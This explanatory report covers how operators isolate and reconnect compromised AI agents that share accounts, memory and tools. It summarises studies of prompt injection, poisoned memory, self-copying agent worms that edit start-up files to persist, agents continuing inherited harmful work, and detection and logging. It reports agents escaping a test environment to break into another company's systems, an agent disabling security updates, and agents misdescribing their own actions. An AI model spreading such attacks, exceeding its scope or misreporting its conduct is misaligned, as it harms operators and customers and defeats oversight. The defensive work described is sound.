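# Containing a compromised AI agent with shared tool access: isolation and reconnection decisions

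## What counts as a compromised agent, and why shared access complicates isolation

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it call tools and act over many steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, match invoices and maintain servers. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its actions. An agent is compromised when it, its credentials or its stored data serve purposes the operator did not authorise. Those purposes are usually an attacker's, but an agent can also act outside its authorisation without an attacker's involvement.

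An operator that suspects a compromise has to contain it, which means stopping the harm from continuing or spreading. This often requires isolation, or cutting some or all of the agent's links to tools, data, networks and other agents. Reconnection comes later, when the operator restores those links in stages or all at once. Neither step would be especially hard if every agent had its own accounts and data, but many agents share logins, databases and stores of notes with other agents, ordinary programs and people. Isolating one agent can therefore stop several others that were working properly.

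### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model a task, stored notes and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, such as looking up a customer's last order. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task ends.

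Most tools require proof of identity before they respond. The harness supplies it, usually as a token, a digital credential that lets software use a service until the token expires or someone revokes it. A token works for whoever presents it, unless the operator has tied it to one machine.

An agent's persistent state consists of the things it uses that outlast a session, including its memory, document indexes, configuration, files and scheduled jobs. Restarting the agent does not change them. In joint guidance, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain treat each of these components as a possible way in for an attacker.

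The harm an agent can do depends at least as much on its harness as on its model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that the two have to be judged as one system. A model with a malicious habit and no permissions may do nothing, while a clean but somewhat gullible model with too many permissions can do a great deal of damage.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a system of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates a separate client for each connection, and each client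 talks to exactly one server, a program that offers a tool or a data source. The design keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or inspecting one another, and the host controls which connections are allowed.

This makes isolation easier, since the host can drop one server and keep the rest. The July version of the protocol also puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway (a checkpoint outside the agent that every tool call passes through) can block calls to one tool without reading their contents. But MCP doesn't separate the systems that the connections reach. Two agents with separate hosts and servers may still log in to the same database under the same username.

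### A company with two agents

In a hypothetical company, a support agent handles customers' messages. It reads and writes the customer database, searches a shared document index, and writes notes about each case to a shared memory. A billing agent reads those notes when it handles charges and refunds. Every night a reporting job, an ordinary program with no language model, produces figures for the managers.

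All three use the same account, so they share one identity and one set of credentials. Perhaps the account existed for the reporting job and whoever set up the agents reused it, which could happen without anyone at the company being reckless.

The set-up resembles one that ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about. In their scenario, an agent sorts support tickets and fetches account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another firm without properly checking its permissions. An attacker takes over that component, uses approvals the agent had stored to reach account-management functions, and then moves to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

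### Kinds of compromise

Suppose the support agent starts exporting customer records it has no reason to touch. At least five different things could be wrong.

A customer's message may have contained instructions that the agent obeyed. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker writes the task, from indirect injection, where the task is harmless but the attacker controls something the agent reads while doing it, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, an attacker typically needs only to be able to supply input or host content that the agent will retrieve. The problem is not rare, if a vendor's figures are a fair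 guide. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, and 47% of the developers had seen an agent do something unintended after it followed instructions buried in content, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026).

An agent may also be working properly while someone else uses its token. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how poor access control often let the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points, collect agents' credentials and use them elsewhere. Criminals also steal credentials this way. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* recounts a case at METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal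 the key for its model provider. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks without needing the agent again. METR valued the consumed credits at about $600,000.

Poisoned memory is harder to detect because the attack and the harm can happen in different sessions. Someone plants a false note, perhaps through an earlier injection, and the agent acts on it in a later task, when the user is honest and the request is ordinary. In the invented company, a note that a certain customer's refunds need no approval could sit in the shared memory for weeks before an agent used it.

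A component may also have been compromised before it was installed, or since. Matsuoka separates a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from an implant in a plug-in, a tool description or a configuration file. Either can stay inactive until the agent reads something that triggers it. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, gives an exploit of the MCP connection for GitHub, a code-hosting service, as an example of this kind of supply-chain weakness.

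Finally, the agent may have departed from its task unprompted. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they cause restarts. SC Media's *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place* discusses a much more serious case, an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing the goal they had been given. It is hard to know how often everyday agents do anything like this. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the survey result in its title, but an injected agent also acts out of scope, so the figure is weak evidence about causes.

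These cases can look alike from outside. Matsuoka notes that a backdoored model, poisoned memory, a bad plug-in and a passing injection can all leave the same record of tool calls, yet require different evidence and remedies. A thief with the token can leave nearly the same entries in the database's own log. The operator has to cut something different in each case, and stopping the support agent, the obvious first move, works much better for some than for others.

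| Kind of compromise | The cut that reaches the cause | What remains if the operator only stops the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The source of the hostile text, and the agent's power to write or send | The text stays in the database or document index, where another agent may read it |
| Stolen credentials | The token itself | The thief carries on |
| Poisoned memory | Every agent's access to the affected notes | The billing agent goes on reading them |
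| Tampered model or plug-in | The component, wherever the company uses it | Other agents with the same component go on running it |
| Unprompted departure | The agent's tools and credentials | Whatever the agent left behind, such as files, scheduled jobs or copies of the token |

A compromise can fit more than one row, as the METR case shows. An injection that writes to memory is also a memory problem, and one that extracts a token is also a credential problem, so finding one kind does not rule out the others.

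### What the US agencies call a control incident

In October 2026 the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the National Security Agency (NSA) adopted "control incident" as the official US term for unprompted departure. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator sets the scope of the task or ensures human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write AI, and they define an agent much as above, as a generative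 model with software that equips it with tools.

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions that result from an adversary's prompt injection or from a deliberately backdoored model are instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. By the same reasoning, an attacker's notes planted in the agent's memory would fall outside the definition, and so would a thief's use of a stolen token, where the agent may have done nothing. Only one of the five kinds in the table would then meet the definition.

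In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot for companies that deploy agents or are harmed by other people's. The complaint has some force, but the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate powerful agents, so the exclusion looks more like a division of labour than an oversight. At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had already proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system, including prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction. They planned separate guidance for each. In the agencies' terms, a control incident originates from the AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unasked.

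The distinction is useful for reporting and research, but much less so in the first hour of a response, because it depends on the cause, which the operator doesn't yet know. The company with the odd exports has to decide about access before anyone can tell whether a customer's message, a thief or the agent's own reasoning caused them.

### The stages of a response, and two ways to get it wrong

Security teams already have an order of work for handling a compromise, and *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) sets out NIST's general version. During detection, the team finds suspicious events and analyses them until it can say whether an incident has occurred. Containment then prevents the incident from expanding. Eradication removes what would let it resume, such as malware, breached accounts and the weaknesses the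 attacker used. Recovery restores systems to normal operation, often from a verified baseline, and confirms that they work. A verified baseline is a copy of software, configuration or data that predates the compromise and that someone has checked for tampering.

The stages overlap more than the list suggests. Nelson and colleagues write that when NIST published the previous edition, in 2012, most incidents were narrow and teams usually resolved them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. A containment measure that a company could tolerate for an afternoon may have to stay in place for much longer, along with its side effects.

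Detection is also fallible. Nelson and colleagues note that anomalies can have harmless causes, and they advise teams to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. The support agent's exports might come from a clumsy but legitimate request by a manager. The operator can therefore isolate a healthy agent or leave a compromised one connected. Automating the response doesn't remove these risks. *AIR*, a 2026 paper that presents a framework for building incident response into the agent's own working loop, lists insufficient protection and over-restriction as possible results of bad configuration.

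When an operator isolates a healthy agent by mistake, work stops and somebody complains, whereas a compromised agent that stays connected may prompt no complaints, particularly if it keeps answering customers politely. Even after a complaint, the reason for the stoppage may take a while to find. A network administrator in the 1Password survey described a major outage that began when an agent kept using an expired credential. The company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts, and tracing the fault took a long time. To a program that depends on it, a credential revoked by the security team looks much like an expired one.

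### One account, three users

Accounts like the invented company's are common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which presents its findings, reports that 43% of organizations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities (the answers overlap). The most common way to contain an agent was to disable identities or revoke tokens, at 49%. The survey doesn't show how many organizations both use shared accounts and contain agents this way, but in those that do, containing one agent stops everything that uses its account.

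The first problem with a shared credential is that every agent using it looks identical in the logs, as Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax observes in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Thakker would give an agent that sorts support tickets its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only routing and labels. In the invented company, the customer database logs an export by the shared account, but the support agent, the billing agent, the reporting job or a stranger with a copy of the token could have made it.

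Shared access makes it hard to isolate a compromised agent without cutting off too much or too little. Suppose a company's support agent, billing agent and nightly report all use the same database account. If the company correctly suspects that the support agent is compromised and revokes the account's token, the billing agent also loses the database, though it is healthy. Some hours later the nightly report fails too, perhaps surprising people who never knew it used that account. Suppose instead that the company shuts down only the support agent. If a copy of the token has already leaked, the thief can still access the database. The billing agent also continues to read whatever the support agent wrote in their shared memory.

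## Tracing what the agent shares and how compromise spreads through it

An operator deciding what to cut off needs two maps of the same systems. A harm map shows how a compromise could spread from the suspect agent. A dependency map shows which legitimate work would stop if a given link were cut. Both maps include the same agents, accounts, databases and people, but connect them differently. In the invented company, a thief with a copied token belongs on the harm map, though no legitimate work depends on the thief. The document index is nearly the opposite. The support agent needs it to answer customers properly, but can't use it to pass anything on to the billing agent because the support agent only searches the index.

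### Drawing the maps

The operator starts the harm map at the suspect agent, listing every identity and token it holds. The operator then lists everything those identities have permission to reach and marks whether the agent has read-only or write access to each item. For each item the agent can write to, the operator adds every reader of that item, then repeats these steps for each reader until no new readers turn up.

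Getting the starting list of agents right may be the hardest part. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry in which every agent has its own keys, and they advise operators to compare it periodically with the agents running. They also warn that agents can start sub-agents that operators don't always see. An agent missing from the registry will probably be missing from both maps.

The operator builds the dependency map from the links, identifying which programs have used each one recently and what relies on those programs. Logs help, but a week of logs will miss a job that runs at the end of the month. Because a shared account hides who made each request, the operator may have to go by the request's time and the machine it came from, or ask the people who own the programs. The map should also show how long each dependent can wait. The company's reporting job runs at night,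 so a cut that lasts from morning to evening does not affect it, but the billing agent fails at the next refund.

The harm map should be based on permissions, and the dependency map on actual use. The reporting job only reads the customer database, so the dependency map should list it as a reader. But it shares an account with the two agents, which need write access, so anyone who tampered with the job could change customer records. An operator who drew the harm map from the logs would miss this risk until someone exploited it.

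### What can travel through each shared part

An attacker who steals a shared account's token gets all the access that any of its users needs, and the compromise spreads further when agents trust each other. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents have come to trust its outputs without checking them. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity. Revoking the agent's token would end its access to the contracts, but other agents might still be acting on what it had already approved.

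A compromised agent can reach other agents through a shared tool that keeps data between calls, such as one that saves files or reuses earlier replies. A currency converter that stores nothing doesn't provide this route. If someone has tampered with the tool itself, every agent that calls it is exposed. An agent can also harm others by using up a shared tool's capacity. If the support agent exhausts a quota with thousands of pointless calls, the billing agent loses access to the tool even though no malicious data has reached it.

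A compromised agent that can only read a data source can copy secrets out, which may be serious, but it can't change the source for everyone else. Harm spreads from a read-only source when somebody outside plants something in it, which then reaches all the readers at once. An agent with write access can itself change what others will read, and the change remains after the agent stops. The company therefore has to check what the support agent can read if it is worried about leaked records, and what the agent can write and who reads it if it is worried about spread. Access is read-only only if the agent has no write permission, since an agent that has never written somewhere may still be able to.

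The number of readers also affects how far a compromise spreads. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, notes that one agent reaches all the others on a forum where every agent reads every post.

The study also distinguishes spread by infection from harm that requires no infection, in which agents that are working correctly amplify what a compromised agent wrote. For example, the billing agent could pay out because of a false note in the shared memory. Inspecting the billing agent would reveal nothing wrong, because its own software, instructions and credentials would be unchanged.

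### Paths that nobody meant to create

Networks are easy to leave off the harm map because often nobody decided to share them. In September 2026, a team at Tencent's security group Zhuque Lab looked for this kind of unplanned sharing in software that tests agents. Its paper, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), examined 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, use a terminal, browse the web, operate desktops and phones, or call business software. The designers meant separate runs to be independent in every case. The team read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five local tests.

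The clearest result came from mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs its commands in Docker containers, which are packaged environments that keep a program apart from others on the same machine. It started each container without giving it a separate network, so Docker put them all on its default one. The team started a small service in one container and read from it in another. Three freshly generated markers arrived intact, although the receiving container had no copy of the served file beforehand and the two containers shared no folder. When the team switched off the receiver's network, the transfer failed, but the receiver's local commands still worked.

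Harbor, another test system, gives each project a separate network, and the same kind of request timed out there. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, one attempt could overwrite another's files because they shared a workspace. Some web-browsing tests gave each agent a separate browser but pointed them at the same application and account settings. The team found this shared path by reading the code and did not show anything passing between agents through it.

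These tests involved no language model, and the team supplied the address of the other container, so they show that data could cross but not that an agent would find the way unaided. The 14 cases were also chosen deliberately, so they give no rate for agent deployments in general. Still, separate containers, task names or browser windows don't justify leaving an arrow off a harm map. A simple way to check is to write a marker in one place and try to read it in the other.

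Compromise can also spread through documents that people share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations of personal assistants that have private memories and cannot message one another. One assistant reads a poisoned document and stores its instructions. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant writes the instructions into it and sends it to the attacker's server, which inserts a clean copy of the attack. A colleague's assistant then reads the document. In groups of 30 assistants that started with three poisoned documents, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% with the two most susceptible models.

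The spread was very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and their onward transmissions brought its total to 22 of that run's 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory didn't end an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected document again. The main experiments relied on connections to the attacker's server, which strict limits on outbound connections would have prevented. The researchers had also tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, an operator short of time would do well to start with the documents and agents that have the most readers.

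### The two maps for the invented company

The table puts both maps side by side. An arrow means that harm could travel that way.

| Shared part | Paths on the harm map | Who needs it on the dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| Database account | Anyone with the token → customer records | Both agents during the day, the reporting job at night |
| Customer records | Support agent → records → billing agent and nightly report | Both agents and the reporting job |
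| Document index | Planted document → support agent | Support agent, to answer customers |
| Shared memory | Support agent → notes → billing agent → refunds | Billing agent, to understand each case |
| Nightly report | Altered records → report → managers | Managers, the next morning |
| Replies to customers | Support agent → customers | Customers waiting for an answer |

Cutting off the account would be awkward because it would stop all three programs. The shared memory looks like a more promising place to cut, because only the billing agent depends on it and the company could perhaps have a person check refunds for a day.

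Because stored data stays in use after the support agent stops, the harm map needs dates as well. If the odd exports began on Tuesday, the company should mark every note and record the agent has written since then, and probably for some time before. (Cleaning the shared memory is a separate job, which comes after containment.)

### How readily an agent continues another's harmful work

An arrow on the harm map shows only that something can reach a recipient, not whether the recipient will act on it. Wu and colleagues tested the latter with a benchmark of 20 scenarios, including a refund, a software release, a medical email and the shutdown of a model. Each scenario gave the agent two lookup tools, one tool that would break a rule, and one that would finish the job safely.

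The team used a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals to produce the harmful work. The model accepted a malicious request, looked up the relevant facts and prepared the forbidden action. The team froze the record just before that action ran, then gave it to a different agent as that agent's own history, with a one-word instruction to continue. For comparison, the team also gave the second agent an ordinary task and, separately, the malicious request with no history. A protected log counted harm only if the second agent itself carried out the forbidden action.

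| Recipient model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct malicious request | Harm after inheriting the unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The GLM-5.3 row is perhaps the most informative, because the model did no harm on normal tasks and mostly resisted the direct request, yet completed the forbidden action in more than half the scenarios when the action looked like work already under way. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks and a good record of refusing malicious users are therefore both weak evidence that an agent will resist a compromised neighbour.

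A follow-up experiment cut the inherited record short. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when it received roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of the record, but did harm in 85% of runs when it received all of it. The runs without harm timed out or ended unresolved, so they are not evidence of recovery. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of its 60 shortened runs, and in all six the record ended with a complete tool call. A fully prepared action seems to influence the next agent more than a long stretch of bad reasoning does, though the team calls this part exploratory. Operators still have a reason to be careful with unfinished tasks. If the company stops the support agent and hands its queue to a fresh copy, the copy may carry out whatever the old one was about to do.

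Wu and colleagues say they never observed an outbreak. The container test and the 20 scenarios were separate studies, and nobody saw an agent find a path, send harmful work along it and convert a recipient that then did the same. The harmful records came from a single modified model, and natural failures may look different. Each model ran each scenario once per condition, so even with no harm in 20 runs, the true rate of harm on normal tasks could be as high as 13.9% (the one-sided 95% limit). The set-up was also hard on the recipients, because each saw the bad work as its own past work and was told to continue. The billing agent would see the support agent's work as notes, which it might or might not treat with more suspicion.

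A busy fleet can easily have a spontaneous failure even when the rate per task is very low. Suppose an agent goes wrong unprompted once in 1,000 tasks, and that the failures are independent. Over 2,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. What happens next depends on the agent's connections and on the recipients at the other end.

### Attacks that copy themselves

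Researchers had demonstrated the full cycle, in which each victim infects the next, before the Tencent study, though they used an attacker's text rather than a spontaneous failure. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, an attack on email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting replies. A hostile email contains an instruction to repeat the email's own text. The assistant stores the message, later retrieves it, and copies it into a reply, which the next assistant stores. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything. According to Matsuoka, the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The test was controlled, and the researchers did not observe such a worm on public email.

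*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) extended the idea to agents that work together. In one experiment, an agent read a poisoned document and passed its work down a line of other agents. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when they all saw all of it. In another experiment, agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. One infected agent was enough to infect a whole group of 10 in under five turns, and a group of 50 in about 11. The infection spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

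The town experiment also bears on shared memory. Each agent retrieved only its three highest-ranked memories, and a language model helped set the ranking. The hostile text spread when it included an instruction to rate it 10 out of 10. Without that line, GPT-4o rated it 1.94 on average and the infection died out within a few turns. A planted note does nothing until an agent retrieves it, but an operator can't count on it going unretrieved, because the attacker can write it to rank highly. The models in these tests are long out of date, so the exact rates matter less now than the mechanism.

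*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) describes a worm that attacks OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads a set of text files that it treats as authoritative. The worm gets the agent to edit one of these files in two places. One edit adds the attacker's task to the start-up steps, so the task runs whenever the agent restarts. The other adds a rule to send the worm to others whenever the agent is active in a shared channel.

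The team ran 2,250 trials with five models, three ways of delivering the worm and three harmful tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the edit stayed in the file, the task ran after a restart, and the agent then included the worm in its answer to a routine message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Add-on packages from a public marketplace succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The worm almost always persisted, and in a separate set of 90 trials it was still in the file after five restarts every time.

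In one defence test, blocking the agent's shell commands, which run programs on its computer, stopped all the harmful tasks. But the worm still wrote itself into the file in 75% of trials, and the agent still sent it on in 70%. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would probably clear such an agent while it was still spreading the worm. Running all the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear afterwards, stopped the worm completely because the edit never reached the real file. None of the 82 public configuration files that the team could read had this setting on.

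The attack also works on agents other than OpenClaw. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports chains of three hops between different agent frameworks, carried by files that persist between sessions. But Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because their test channels had no ordinary messages to bury the hostile one and no people who might notice an odd request to edit a configuration file.

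### Whether clean-up can keep pace

Zhang and colleagues use their success rate in a simple infection model. Let *k* be the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts in each cycle of interaction, and *p* the chance that a contact succeeds. While nearly all agents are still uninfected, each infected agent causes *k* × *p* new infections per cycle. With five contacts and the average success rate, that is 5 × 0.63 = 3.15. Let *c* be the share of infected agents that the operator cleans in each cycle. The worm can infect a cleaned agent again.

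Suppose ten agents in a large fleet are infected. After one cycle they have infected about 31 more, for a total of roughly 41. If the operator then cleans 5% of them, 39 remain. Cleaning half leaves 21, which is still more than the original ten. Cleaning 80% leaves 8, and the infection dies out if the operator keeps cleaning 80% each cycle.

The number of infected agents shrinks when (1 + *kp*)(1 − *c*) is less than 1, that is, when *c* is greater than *kp* ÷ (1 + *kp*). The paper's model uses continuous rates, ln(1 + *kp*) for infection and −ln(1 − *c*) for clean-up, but they give the same threshold.

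Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent clean-up can't by itself prevent a compromise of the whole ecosystem, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. They base the conclusion on two clean-up rates. With five contacts, infection settles at 95–97% of agents at 5% clean-up per cycle, and at 37–58%, depending on the model, at 50%. The formulas support these results, but they also show that the spread would end at a clean-up rate of about 67% for the most resistant model and about 81% for the least resistant. The paper's chart also shows the infection dying out at 50% clean-up when each agent has only one contact.

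The formula above assumes that clean-up can catch an agent in the same cycle it becomes infected. If new infections always escape clean-up until the next cycle, the condition becomes *c* greater than *kp*, which is much harder to meet. The table uses the average success rate of 63%.

| Contacts per cycle | New infections per infected agent | Clean-up needed if it catches new infections at once | Clean-up needed if new infections escape for a cycle |
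|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | More than 39% | More than 63% |
| 2 | 1.26 | More than 56% | Impossible |
| 5 | 3.15 | More than 76% | Impossible |

In the last column, even two contacts are too many. An operator that cleaned every known infected agent each cycle would then find more infected agents than it had just cleaned. So the claim about clean-up is wrong as a general rule, but it may well be right for a densely connected fleet with human responders. If agents exchange messages every few minutes, the operator would have to find and clean three-quarters of the infected ones that often, including those that show no symptoms.

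A different contact pattern gives a different threshold. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, model agents that talk in random pairs, where one asks and the other answers, and infection passes only from asker to answerer. It spreads if the chance of infection in such an exchange is more than twice the chance of recovery per round. At a 63% success rate, a recovery rate of about 32% would be enough to stop it. (Their own defence removes the hostile images from infected agents' stores.)

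None of these inputs is well known for a real company. Zhang and colleagues assumed the five contacts. Their 63% allows the worm up to three attempts on each target, and first attempts succeeded only 22–62% of the time, depending on the model. On the other hand, the 63% leaves out carriers that spread the worm without running its task. The 40–95% from the Tencent scenarios can't serve as *p* either, because it measures how often recipients did harm, not how often they passed anything on. Wu and colleagues say a real estimate would need contact rates and recovery times from the same deployment.

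Chance also matters when an outbreak starts from one agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* models this as a branching process, in which each infected agent has a fixed number of contacts it could infect. With two contacts, a 63% success rate and no clean-up, each infected agent infects 1.26 others on average, yet about a third of outbreaks would die out by chance. One compromise that failed to spread is therefore weak evidence that the next one won't.

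The model is still useful for comparing responses. Reducing contacts from five to one lowers the required clean-up rate from 76% to 39%, which is a strong argument for cutting links before cleaning agents. In the simulations of shared documents, most of the spread went through a few widely read documents and agents, so cutting those links may achieve more than the average suggests. The formula adds little to the harm map for the invented company, which has only two agents. The company has one path to check, from the support agent's notes to the billing agent, and can read those notes directly.

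## Judging whether the agent is compromised

By reading the shared notes, the company may learn that someone tampered with them, but not whether a manager, a hostile message or a thief caused the support agent's odd exports. Before it acts, the company can at least estimate how likely a compromise is and which part of the system it affects. How much access to cut off depends on both.

### How much each sign counts

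A sign is evidence of compromise only if it appears more often in compromised sessions than in healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. If 40% of compromised sessions and 2% of healthy ones contain a bulk export, the ratio is 20, and an export is fairly strong evidence of compromise. A sign that appears in 90% of both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

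SC Media suggests watching for tool calls outside the agent's task, credentials used from unexpected places, and output volume more than three standard deviations above the agent's average. Spotting calls outside the task requires a record of what each agent is supposed to do. Most organisations don't have one, so SC Media proposes starting with a manual list of the agents that do the most sensitive work.

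The same sign can be strong evidence of compromise for one agent and weak evidence for another. If the support agent only ever writes to customers on file, a message to an unknown address is hard to explain innocently, but an agent that browses the web routinely connects to new destinations. Unexpected writes deserve particular attention when they change the agent's own instructions, start-up files or scheduled jobs, because few tasks require such changes and the OpenClaw worm used them to survive restarts. A request that uses the company's token from an unfamiliar machine suggests theft, unless somebody has moved the reporting job to a new server, but it is weak evidence that the agent itself is compromised.

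Injected text in the agent's context is strong evidence of an attempted attack but weak evidence that the attack succeeded. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some tools return planted instructions. Five known attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the runs where the attack succeeded, 94.7% of those where it failed, and none of the runs without an attack. The likelihood ratio between success and failure is therefore only about 1.05. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) makes the same distinction, and doesn't count an attack as successful if the model only quotes, translates, warns about or refuses the planted instruction. An operator who finds hostile text should look at what the agent did next.

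Some compromises produce almost none of these signs, as when the billing agent pays an ordinary-looking refund because of a planted note.

### Which records to trust

The best records come from the systems that received the agent's requests, such as the database, the mail server and the payment processor. A compromised agent usually can't alter these records unless it has administrator rights on those systems. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder treats these logs as independent evidence and the agent's own description of its actions as a claim to check. The logs show what happened but not why, and if an account is shared, they don't show who used it.

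The gateway's log comes next. It is also kept outside the agent, and it includes blocked calls, which never reached the receiving systems. But if someone steals the token and bypasses the gateway, the log won't show those calls.

The operator needs the harness's log to find the cause, because it can hold the instructions and documents the model was reading. The log ranks lower because it is often on the same machine as the agent, and an agent that can run commands there may be able to edit the log. In their October guidance, the US agencies advise operators to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that include rejected tool calls, and to keep agents away from them, according to the National Law Review. The agencies also want operators to monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The TechRadar article objects that this list leaves out identity and tokens, which is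 a serious gap for a company that needs to know who used a shared account. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still planning its work on logging for AI incidents, so more detailed official advice may take a while.

The operator can use these logs to reconstruct what SC Media calls a decision trace, which lists what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. The investigator works backwards from the odd export to the point where the agent left its task. A separate chain links the credential to the person who authorised its use. SC Media considers an operator ready if it can produce that chain within two minutes.

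The agent's explanation of its own behaviour ranks last. Some systems show summaries of the model's reasoning, but SC Media warns that nobody has verified how faithfully they reflect the computation. An agent that recognises an attack may still have obeyed it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models carry out tasks on web pages that held injections and, in a separate test, classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the page as an attack in the separate test. The agent's account can still provide leads. If the support agent blames a particular customer's message, somebody can read it.

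### From an alert to a probability

Suppose 1% of the support agent's sessions are compromised, and a monitor raises an alert in 90% of compromised sessions and 5% of healthy ones. A second sign, an export to an unfamiliar address, appears in 40% of compromised sessions and 2% of healthy ones. For now, assume the two signs are independent within each group, so that an alert makes the export neither more nor less likely.

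| Out of 10,000 sessions | Compromised | Healthy | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Sessions with an alert | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sessions with an alert and the second sign | 36 | About 10 | 78% |

Most alerts are false, even though the monitor is fairly good, because healthy sessions far outnumber compromised ones. If the company handles 10,000 sessions a week and each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the 585 alerts will take about 146 hours to check.

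Bayes' rule gives the same results without counting sessions, by multiplying the odds of compromise by the likelihood ratio of each new sign. The odds start at 1 to 99. The alert's ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 99, or about 15%. The second sign's ratio is 20, which raises them to 360 to 99, or about 78%. If the monitor stays silent instead, the ratio is 10 ÷ 95 and the chance of compromise falls to about 0.1%. Whether 15% or 78% justifies cutting off the agent's access depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

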